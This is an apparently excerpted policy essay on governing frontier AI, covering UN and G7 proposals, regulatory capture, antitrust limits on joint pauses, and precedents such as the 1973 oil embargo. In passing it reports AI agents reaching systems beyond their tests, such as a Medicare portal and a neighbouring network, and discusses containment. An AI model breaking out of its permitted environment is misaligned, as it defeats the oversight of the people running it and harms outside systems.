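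A private body can get in the way of statutory regulation, as happened with the British press. In 1990 a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt gave newspapers a last chance to regulate themselves. They set up and paid for the Press Complaints Commission, which had no power to fine them. Calcutt reviewed it in 1993, judged it ineffective and recommended a tribunal created by law, but the government declined to set one up.

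In 2009 the commission looked into claims of widespread phone hacking at the *News of the World* and reported finding no new evidence of it. Two years later the public learned that the newspaper had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The commission withdrew its report, and the newspapers eventually replaced the commission with another private body.

The commission was only one cause of the delay. Ministers were also afraid of the newspapers, and they had a respectable reason to keep the state away from the press, though that reason applies much less to dangerous AI models. The commission did resolve many ordinary complaints. But its existence let ministers say that somebody was already dealing with the problem, and they could keep saying so for 18 years after Calcutt told them otherwise.

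A rough calculation shows how much delay would be too much. Suppose serious AI incidents happen once a year on average, and that a private body would prevent a fifth of them and a stronger public body three-fifths. Suppose also that without a private body, governments would set up the public one in three years. There would then be 5.8 incidents over ten years on average, three before the public body started and 2.8 afterwards.

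If the private body started today and did not delay the public one, the average would fall to 5.2. But each year of delay would add 0.4, so a delay of 18 months would cancel the benefit. The private body could also help the public one start sooner, for example by developing tests that the public body could take over. If the public body started a year earlier as a result, the average would fall to 4.8. These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect on timing can easily matter more than the quality of the private body's own work.

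The early signs for AI are not good. The White House has reportedly asked the labs to go first, so the private effort has already given the government a reason to wait. A law that set a date for compulsory rules would largely solve this problem, which is why Bengio's request for a roadmap to a mandatory system matters. The fourth premise is convincing if such a date is set, but otherwise it depends on the goodwill of later governments and companies.

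### Accepting the offer and enforcing it

Brookings argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer of shared standards, but that governments and civil society should help write them and governments should make them enforceable. The companies want common rules partly because differing national laws would divide their market. Amodei asked the G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". This gives governments leverage, since only they can give the companies uniform rules.

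Brookings would also extend the standards from how AI systems work to how companies behave. The standards could cover whether outside developers can connect to a company's models, whether smaller firms can get the compute they need, and whether auditors can review the company's conduct. This is one of the few ways a standards body might affect who gets compute, although the owners would still be the ones renting it out.

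Brookings takes its examples from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which makes it harder for its banks to do business abroad. The Basel Committee, which central bankers set up in 1974, writes capital rules for banks, and national regulators enforce them. (Brookings wrongly says the G7 created the committee after the 2008 crisis.) AI standards could work like the Basel rules if national regulators kept noncompliant models off the market.

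Enforcement would improve the results of Altman's forum, but it would also make participation more important. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members, while more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, so most of them follow rules they had no vote on. If the G7 copied this arrangement for AI, adding campaign groups from G7 countries wouldn't give Kenya a say. The proposal is still better than the companies' version, because somebody with a public mandate could overrule the companies. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, though in this case it argues for more control over them.

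### A call from presidents and prime ministers

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that asks for more than a G7 forum. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
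- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. A week later, Stan counted 21 countries and the EU, and the statement remains open to others. Most of the signatories lead democracies, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and South Africa. This makes the statement the best evidence so far that a public body could win the kind of consent Buchanan and Keohane require.

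The statement is only evidence of willingness to explore, though. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The statement calls for mandatory testing but doesn't specify who would compel the companies. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier labs, didn't sign.

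Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, so countries can join before they have settled the hardest questions. Balakrishnan would start with comparable testing methods and incident reports. Biometric Update notes that this would leave open whether one country would accept another's evaluations and whether the international body would have any enforcement powers of its own.

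### What the scientists asked for

The October letter proposed an international body with the narrower job of overseeing containment, which means keeping a model from reaching computers it isn't supposed to use. The letter's signatories came from 34 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in AI. Under the proposal, developers would at first keep frontier models on machines with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

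The scientists wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to an existential threat. Poor engineering is also a good reason for containment standards, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had a different objection, that the AI Act was already sufficient for rogue AI. That may be true within Europe, but an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a European company before the model is on sale in Europe.

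A public register would be a particularly useful part of the scheme because outsiders can't challenge a body's record without knowing about the incidents it failed to prevent. The register would also let them check the labs' claims. The proposal doesn't address who gets models or chips, which should make it easier for rival governments to accept.

### What the UN has built so far

The UN already has two AI bodies, neither of which makes rules. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and has 40 members from all five UN regions. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint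 Inspection Unit Members*.

The panel's first report made no policy recommendations because its leaders thought recommendations would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This probably helps the panel keep the support of governments that disagree about policy, but it means someone else has to turn the evidence into rules.

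The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government an equal seat. Representatives of 170 countries took part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but it has a mandate for only one more, in New York in May 2027. In the written submissions beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A body that the labs design will naturally concentrate on safety testing, and many governments would see that as addressing other groups' priority instead of their own.

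The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support for that session. Supporters of Singapore's convention want the Assembly to go further and open negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging it to do so. The informal meeting won't open negotiations, but it could show which governments would back a resolution to open them.

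A vote in November showed how hard this will be. Russia and four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, introduced a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions about civilian AI and development, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. A committee that includes every UN member approved it by 79 votes to 57. The opponents included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Canada said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU thought the draft prejudged a separate UN process.

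The draft comfortably won a simple majority but did badly by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because so many democracies voted against it. Some of those democracies had signed the September call for a UN institution, so they were objecting to this draft and how it came about, not to a UN role in AI. A proposal from Singapore or Norway might do much better.

The United States is the harder problem. Its science adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Without American support, a UN body could collect incident reports and compare tests, but it couldn't inspect an American lab. A body that claimed it could would soon fail the condition of integrity.

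### A voice for people without chips or labs

Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Hospitals, banks and ministries in those countries still use AI. The Australian case shows that a country can be at risk without being a customer, since OpenAI was only testing its agent when the agent reached the Medicare portal.

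One old principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A frontier model can affect almost anyone, so taken literally this would give the whole world a vote on every release. A stricter principle gives a say only to those who have to obey the rules, which under the labs' authority would be the labs themselves. Neither principle is much help by itself. It seems more sensible to base how much say people are owed on what the body can do to them.

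A body that only publishes methods for testing models owes a country such as Malawi notice, a chance to comment and access to the results. If the body certifies countries and withholds models from those that fail, it owes Malawi a seat, written reasons and an appeal. A body that shared out chips would owe Malawi a vote, because it would be deciding whether the country could have a data centre at all. No company has proposed such a body, but Belfield's proposal for conditional access to chips would come close.

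If each country had one vote, a majority without labs could write rules that the countries with labs would ignore. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, requires two majorities when its members can't agree. A decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries and of countries that provide 60% of the money. An AI body with 60 members, three of them with frontier labs, could require 31 votes, including two from the countries with labs. Any two of those countries could then block a rule, but all three together would still need 28 other members to pass one.

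Voting rights are of little use to a government that can't afford to attend. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Poorer countries can attend in large numbers. At a June meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 government delegations came from countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. But attending doesn't by itself give them influence, because a delegation of two can't follow 25 technical projects at once. A body that wanted their views would have to pay for travel, technical staff and perhaps some testing capacity in each region.

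Giving a government a seat also doesn't guarantee that its people are represented, especially if they can't vote that government out. Parliamentarians for Global Action, the network behind the legislators' declaration, wants parliaments to help shape and scrutinise any UN agreement. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, proposes global citizens' assemblies on AI. Parliaments or assemblies could help decide how much risk is acceptable. They would be much less useful to a hospital in Nairobi that had just lost access to a model. The hospital would need the reasons for the decision and someone independent who could reverse it within days.

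## Could the companies turn such a body to their own advantage?

The companies could turn such a body to their own advantage, probably without breaking any laws. A body that relies on frontier labs for money, staff and test results would tend to adopt the labs' view of what safety requires. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies influence policy, but much less that they have captured a regulator. Competition law limits rivals' ability to agree to slow down. An exemption would make such agreements easier but would also remove one of the few existing protections against abuse. Independent boards help less than their supporters suggest. Compulsory funding and a right of appeal for outsiders would help more, but both need government backing.

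### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get regulation that benefits them. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors is worth $50 million to each of four companies and costs each of 400 million customers 50 cents. The companies will hire lobbyists, and most customers won't notice. Stigler was writing about government regulators, so a public agency can also be captured. He listed limits on new entrants and restraints on substitute products among the favours that industries seek. A costly licence for new frontier labs would limit entry, and a ban on open-weight models would remove a substitute for closed ones.

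Companies can also benefit from good rules, so a rule that pleases the labs isn't proof of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which requires anyone who alleges capture to give a defensible account of the public interest, then show that regulation moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

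The test for capture is demanding. Heron, Lakeside's invented model, broke into a neighbouring network in 6 of 50 attempts when the standard allowed one. Suppose the testing body then raised the limit to six. That would suit Lakeside, but the testers might have raised it because they found that ambiguous instructions caused most of the break-ins. To call the change capture, a critic would need evidence that six break-ins are too many and that Lakeside pressed for the new limit.

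Established companies sometimes want heavy rules that keep out competitors, but they may prefer light rules that cost them less. Carpenter calls weakening regulation for this second purpose "corrosive capture". Critics accuse AI companies of seeking both kinds of rules.

### Why international rules are easier to bend

Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that the public needs both open procedures and outsiders with enough information, money and persistence to use them. International rule-making often lacks both. Delegates discuss technical drafts far from the people the rules will affect. A large company can send the same three specialists to every meeting for five years, while a consumer group may be able to afford only one trip.

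A scandal can draw more outsiders into standard-setting, but their interest often fades before anyone writes the detailed rules. The attack on Hugging Face made AI safety front-page news in the summer of 2026. If SAFA, the labs' planned standards authority, starts early in 2027, its committees will do most of their drafting long after the attack.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies concerned.

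### Money, staff and test results

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing to credit rating, in which the companies that issue securities pay the agencies that rate those securities. Payment can influence testing even when it doesn't buy a particular result. For example, a manager at the testing organization who wants a contract renewed may decide that an awkward finding needs another month of checking.

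Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to Anthropic. Accenture could survive losing one client, but the people who run that contract may depend on it. The article also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives funding from an organization whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. That connection is a good reason for METR to disclose its funding, but it isn't evidence that METR has evaluated any company leniently.

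Staff on loan from the labs could have divided loyalties too. Thomas wants member companies to lend engineers to the committees that draft rules, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. An engineer on a one-year loan from Google still depends on Google for her next promotion. Even if she never thinks about that, she may assume that Google's way of testing models is the normal way. Thomas would also hire permanent staff who answer to the board, which should help as long as the staff on loan don't outnumber them.

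The labs also control much of what testers can find out. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently give evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator who embarrasses a lab may therefore get less access to its next release. A lab can also limit how long the testers have and which tools the model may use. If Lakeside gave them three days with Heron and no practice network, they would accurately report no break-ins, even if Heron were capable of them.

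### Who counts as frontier

A lab could use the definition of "frontier" to burden a challenger or to escape the rules itself. For example, a threshold based on hacking ability would cover a company that specialises in programming tools but might miss one whose models are better at biology.

Early members will have a lot of say in such choices. Thomas expects developers that join a voluntary body to gain "first-mover advantage in setting norms". He presents this as an incentive to join, but it also creates a risk that they will set norms that favour themselves. His plan would make companies that deploy open-weight models pay for safety tests without giving them any part in running the body, though a public registry of tested models would reduce the cost.

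### The same bill for two labs

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture because it creates "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells.

Suppose a rule requires every lab to employ 20 safety engineers and an outside auditor. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per engineer, plus $4 million for the auditor, each lab would pay $24 million a year. Suppose also that a large lab has annual revenue of $24 billion and a small lab has $240 million. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* reports the smaller figure as the annual recurring revenue of the Canadian company Cohere.

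| Rule | Large lab pays | Small lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for both | $24 million (0.1% of revenue) | $24 million (10%) |
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | $24 million (0.1%) | Nothing |
| Shared testing, paid for by a levy on revenue | $47.5 million (0.2%) | $0.5 million (0.2%) |

If both labs had the same duties, the small lab might lose its whole profit. The large lab might support the rule, because if the small lab closed and a fifth of its business went to the large one, the large lab would gain $48 million in revenue, twice what the rule cost it. The levy costs the two labs the same $48 million in total as equal duties do, but it takes the same share of each lab's revenue.

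The exemption protects a small lab only until it grows. A lab whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would take on a bill larger than its extra revenue, and it might prefer to sell itself to a bigger competitor. Phasing in the duties would avoid this.

Delay can have a similar effect. In August, Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences, and would leave models in long queues, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A lab with several models on sale can wait more easily than one that has spent all its money on its next release.

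An unequal burden isn't necessarily against the public interest, because small labs can build dangerous models too. Thomas points out that taking part would cost little compared with frontier compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that a leading training run cost about $500 million in 2025, so $24 million would have added less than 5%. Fixed costs are a much more serious barrier for the small custom models that worry Sacks. His objection is therefore much stronger against a low threshold than against one that covers only frontier models.

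### What the evidence on AI shows

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture and how companies might pursue them. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The industry's high status and its influence over the media each came up in 7.

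These experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals, while Sacks fears rules that are too heavy. The counts are also limited evidence, because they show how many experts mentioned a method, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety work, including evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

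Lobbying has grown since those interviews. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each reported roughly $3 million for 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated from the EU's transparency register that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU by 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on every subject, so it is a poor measure of influence over AI rules.

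Companies also fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours AI regulation. Spending totals can't show which side prevailed or whether the public lost.

Documents about a particular rule are more useful. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the final AI Act didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI wanted this result and worked for it. But OpenAI may not have caused it, because Google and Microsoft had argued for something similar. The public may not have lost out either, because the Act imposes separate duties on general-purpose models.

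The White House's retreat from a supervised standards body may come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. If the public needed that supervisor, and if opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang was decisive, the retreat would be corrosive capture. But the plan also lacked support inside the administration, so it is not yet clear how much their opposition mattered. Neither man's company is among the labs planning SAFA.

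### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the best-known accusation against those labs on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked for help with coordination. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the leading labs "a cartel by any other name". He objected that a few Silicon Valley companies wanted to set the world's safety standards and the speed of progress while asking for looser competition rules. As one precedent, he cited an American regulator's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify.

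Two days later, Gomez told an investment summit that the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also wanted countries to coordinate. His position is closer to the UN and G7 proposals than to no regulation.

Cohere has its own interest in the argument, though Gomez could still be right about American labs. Cohere is likely to gain customers as distrust of those labs grows, because it sells models that customers can run on their own machines. It agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). When the US government's June order took Anthropic's models offline, Cohere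 reported a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments.

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. There is no public evidence that the labs have done any of these. Writing a common safety test doesn't make them a cartel, especially if the test is voluntary and open to anyone. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to a cartel agreement, because it would restrict what each lab could develop.

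Such limits could also protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a limit on training compute would benefit the leading lab depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of compute and a challenger's uses 40. If both may grow by 50% a year, the leader reaches 225 units after two years and the challenger 90, so the gap more than doubles. If nobody may exceed 120 units, the leader stops there while the challenger still reaches 90. Governments could therefore partly test the cartel charge by asking which limit the labs prefer. Under either limit the labs would still buy their own chips, so the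 body wouldn't be allocating compute.

### When rivals may agree to slow down

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, including plain agreements between rivals to limit output, as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is no defence.

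Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might put a joint pause in this category. Even if the court applied the rule of reason, the labs' safety argument might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Labs that lost could owe three times the damage they caused. Felstead also notes that firm promises, checks and penalties would make a pause more effective but would also help to prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.

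Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement restricted technical development, though it didn't fix prices. An agreement that labs sign in California can break the same law if they carry it out in Europe.

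| What the labs agree | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about attacks | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Write a voluntary safety test | Usually lawful if it doesn't exclude rivals | Usually lawful if the process is open and companies stay free to differ |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger a pause | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Cap training compute or the pace of development | High risk; possibly illegal *per se* | High risk unless it qualifies for an exemption |
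| Delay releases together | High risk; possibly illegal *per se* | High risk unless it qualifies for an exemption |

A lab that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so these rules don't stop it. Labs may also jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, because American law protects petitions to the government. And if a statute ordered them to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy.

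The EU can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the Commission or a court can later disagree. It isn't clear how much weight either would give to preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't the labs' customers.

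American antitrust exemptions are narrower than the debate sometimes suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some research ventures and standards bodies more leniently, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that it only partly protects agreements on the pace of development. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan.

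The Defense Production Act could offer more protection from antitrust law. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between companies if it finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must also find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not serve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against American antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used this procedure to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

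Companies can therefore obtain the exemption on security grounds. A president who accepted the labs' warnings about AI could permit cooperation that would otherwise look like a cartel, and officials could close meetings that involved classified information. The attorney general and the FTC would still monitor the agreement, which is an important protection. But the Act is mainly for securing supplies, so opponents would probably challenge its use to slow research. The European Commission also wouldn't have to recognise the exemption.

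The labs disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an exemption together. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which would go well beyond Amodei's request.

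Lehane is probably right about incident reports and common tests. But a public law would be a better basis than a waiver for binding limits on compute or pace, because legislators would set the limits instead of the companies those limits protect.

### What the labs say in reply

Anthropic's side says it tries to burden frontier companies and help smaller ones. A post archived by The Code cites California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, and says it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have some duties under the law, though not the heaviest ones. The post also favours stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and a speed limit that wouldn't constrain companies that are catching up. With the numbers above, the ceiling would meet that last condition,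 but the equal growth rate would not.

Amodei's November proposal would also restrict Anthropic. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he wants the government to be able to block training or releases. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. A company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would have less reason to offer the government a veto over its own products, although a leading company might accept a delay if everyone else had to wait too.

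*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Frontier labs may be different, because they are asking for regulation unusually early and loudly. The paper also warns that other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, could influence a central AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

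Under Carpenter and Moss's test, labs that sincerely want safety and accidentally shut out a competitor haven't captured anyone. But their actions still hurt the competitor and leave customers with less choice, so safeguards are worth having even if every lab is sincere.

### Would the safeguards work?

A board with an independent majority can stop the labs from openly voting through rules that suit them. Thomas would also have member companies elect the industry governors together, so that no company automatically gets a seat. But a board mostly sees the information its staff give it. If engineers on loan wrote three versions of a rule and a lab supplied all the data, nine independent governors could judge honestly and still have only options that the lab liked. Guaranteed access to models and a permanent technical staff would do more to prevent this than adding another independent governor.

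Companies can't threaten to stop paying a compulsory levy. But Thomas's levy on compute spending would give the body a financial reason to avoid slowing anyone down, a drawback he doesn't discuss. If the body slowed frontier training and compute spending fell by 30%, its income would also fall by 30%. A reserve fund or a guaranteed minimum budget would reduce this problem. An international body would also need every member country to pass the levy into law.

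An easier safeguard would be for the body to publish each draft rule, say who proposed it, and explain why it rejected objections. That would give critics the evidence they need to prove or disprove capture. Some test results could help attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the lab, and giving classified details to the government. They warn that secrecy tends to expand when nobody defines its limits in advance.

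Few good engineers would accept a 12-month ban on working for a frontier lab after they leave the body unless they were paid for it. Suppose the body employs 100 testers at $1 million a year each, and 15 leave every year. Paying them through the ban would cost $15 million a year, or 15% of the payroll, which seems affordable for a body with a levy. Testers should also stay out of decisions about a recent employer. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and make evaluation a career in its own right, so that fewer testers would see the job as a step towards a lab.

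The appeals process needs the most redesign. Appeals in Thomas's plan protect labs from harsh decisions, but a captured body would mostly make lenient ones, which the labs that benefited would have no reason to appeal. Small developers, researchers and foreign governments should therefore be able to challenge approvals as well as refusals. These challenges should be screened early so that rivals can't block every release. The supervisor in Thomas's plan could help by punishing the body for failing to enforce its rules, but the supervisor may answer to a president who wants leniency.

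Some critics would rather have a public regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and promote competition. An agency with both jobs would at least have to consider whether a safety rule was shutting out small companies. Stigler's work suggests that the agency would need most of the same safeguards as an industry-led body would.

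The labs could adopt some of these safeguards without waiting for Congress. Before SAFA launches, its founders could commit to publishing the reasons for its decisions, limiting staff moves between SAFA and the labs, and paying several years of funding in advance. They could also let outsiders, not just members, take complaints to an independent arbitrator.

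## How have comparable industry-run bodies performed?

Industry-run safety bodies have worked best when a government could step in and members had to pay for one another's failures. Both conditions applied to American nuclear operators, and the body they set up to inspect each other has probably made reactors safer. Neither applied to the chemical industry's programme, and its members reduced pollution no faster than other companies. Companies can also allocate scarce resources among themselves, as oil companies did with oil in 1973 and airlines do with slots at busy airports, but the airlines' rules mostly protect those that already hold slots. AI labs currently meet few of the conditions that made the better bodies work.

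### Oil companies in the 1973–74 embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. Seven large companies, five of them American, handled most of the world's traded oil and had to decide how to divide the shortage among countries. Rich countries had left much of their energy supply to these companies since 1945, according to Petrini's *Public Interest, Private Profits* (2014). Their governments had discussed sharing oil in an emergency but couldn't agree on a formula. Japan wanted to share according to each economy's overall needs, while the United States, which produced a lot of its own oil, wanted to share according to imports.

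The companies settled on "equal misery", cutting every country's supply by roughly the same proportion. Sampson writes in *The Reckoning* that they obeyed the embargo by sending Arab oil to countries that were allowed to have it and diverting other oil to countries that weren't. Shell trebled its Nigerian deliveries to the Netherlands and doubled its Iranian ones, so the Dutch shortage was no worse than average. American imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000, but total American supply fell by only 7.4%. That was somewhat more than other countries lost, so the American companies don't seem to have favoured their own country.

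Some governments demanded special treatment. Edward Heath, Britain's prime minister, summoned the heads of Shell and BP and insisted on full supplies. The British government owned half of BP, but BP's chairman refused unless Heath told him in writing which other countries should go short, and Heath backed down. Equal cuts gave the companies a simple answer to such demands, because any exception would have required someone to choose which country got less.

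The arrangement lasted only about five months, and the producers relaxed it before Europe ran seriously short. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analysed the share-out, told Congress that Saudi Arabia could enforce its embargo more easily because it had only four companies to deal with. Oil executives said they had to comply because they operated in Arab countries, according to Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone*. The US government has similar power over Nvidia, so an AI body that relied on a few chip companies would also depend on the governments that could give those companies orders.

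The companies shared oil fairly, but polls found that Americans blamed them more than the Arab governments. Profits at the five biggest American oil companies rose by 38% to 70% in the first nine months of 1974, though Time's *Faisal and Oil* attributes much of the increase to the higher value of oil they already had in storage.

The comparison with AI fails because the oil companies had little use for the oil themselves. Google uses its chips to train its own models as well as to serve customers. If it had to share out compute in a shortage, it would have to decide how much of its own compute to give up.

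### The plan that governments wrote afterwards

In November 1974 a group of oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed in advance how to share oil in a shortage. If the group lost at least 7% of its supply, each member would cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% in a more severe shortage. Members would cover the remaining gap from emergency stocks, in proportion to the stocks they had to hold, which depended on their imports. Countries with more than their share would then let oil go to countries with less.

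Suppose two countries each use 100 units of oil a day. Country A produces half of its oil and imports the rest, while country B imports everything. B then loses 20 units a day, a tenth of their combined supply.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption after a 7% cut | 93 | 93 |
| Oil taken from its own stocks | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the remaining supply | 91 | 89 |
| Supply it has before sharing | 100 | 80 |
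| Transfer | Gives up 9 | Receives 9 |

After the cuts, the two countries need 186 units and have 180, so the other six come from stocks. B draws twice as much from stocks as A because it imports twice as much. The formula bases cuts on consumption and the use of stocks on imports, so it combines the two positions that had divided Japan and the United States.

Governments wrote this rule, but they needed the companies to carry it out. In an emergency, specialists on loan from oil companies would work with the agency in Paris to find cargoes that the companies could divert voluntarily. Governments could order further transfers if the voluntary diversions weren't enough. Companies would have to tell competitors where their oil was going, so a 1975 American law gave them a defence against antitrust suits, with officials monitoring their meetings. The European Commission granted its own exemption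 in 1983.

This division of labour is a good model for AI. The exemption covers companies while they carry out a public rule, but the labs want permission to agree on some of the rules themselves.

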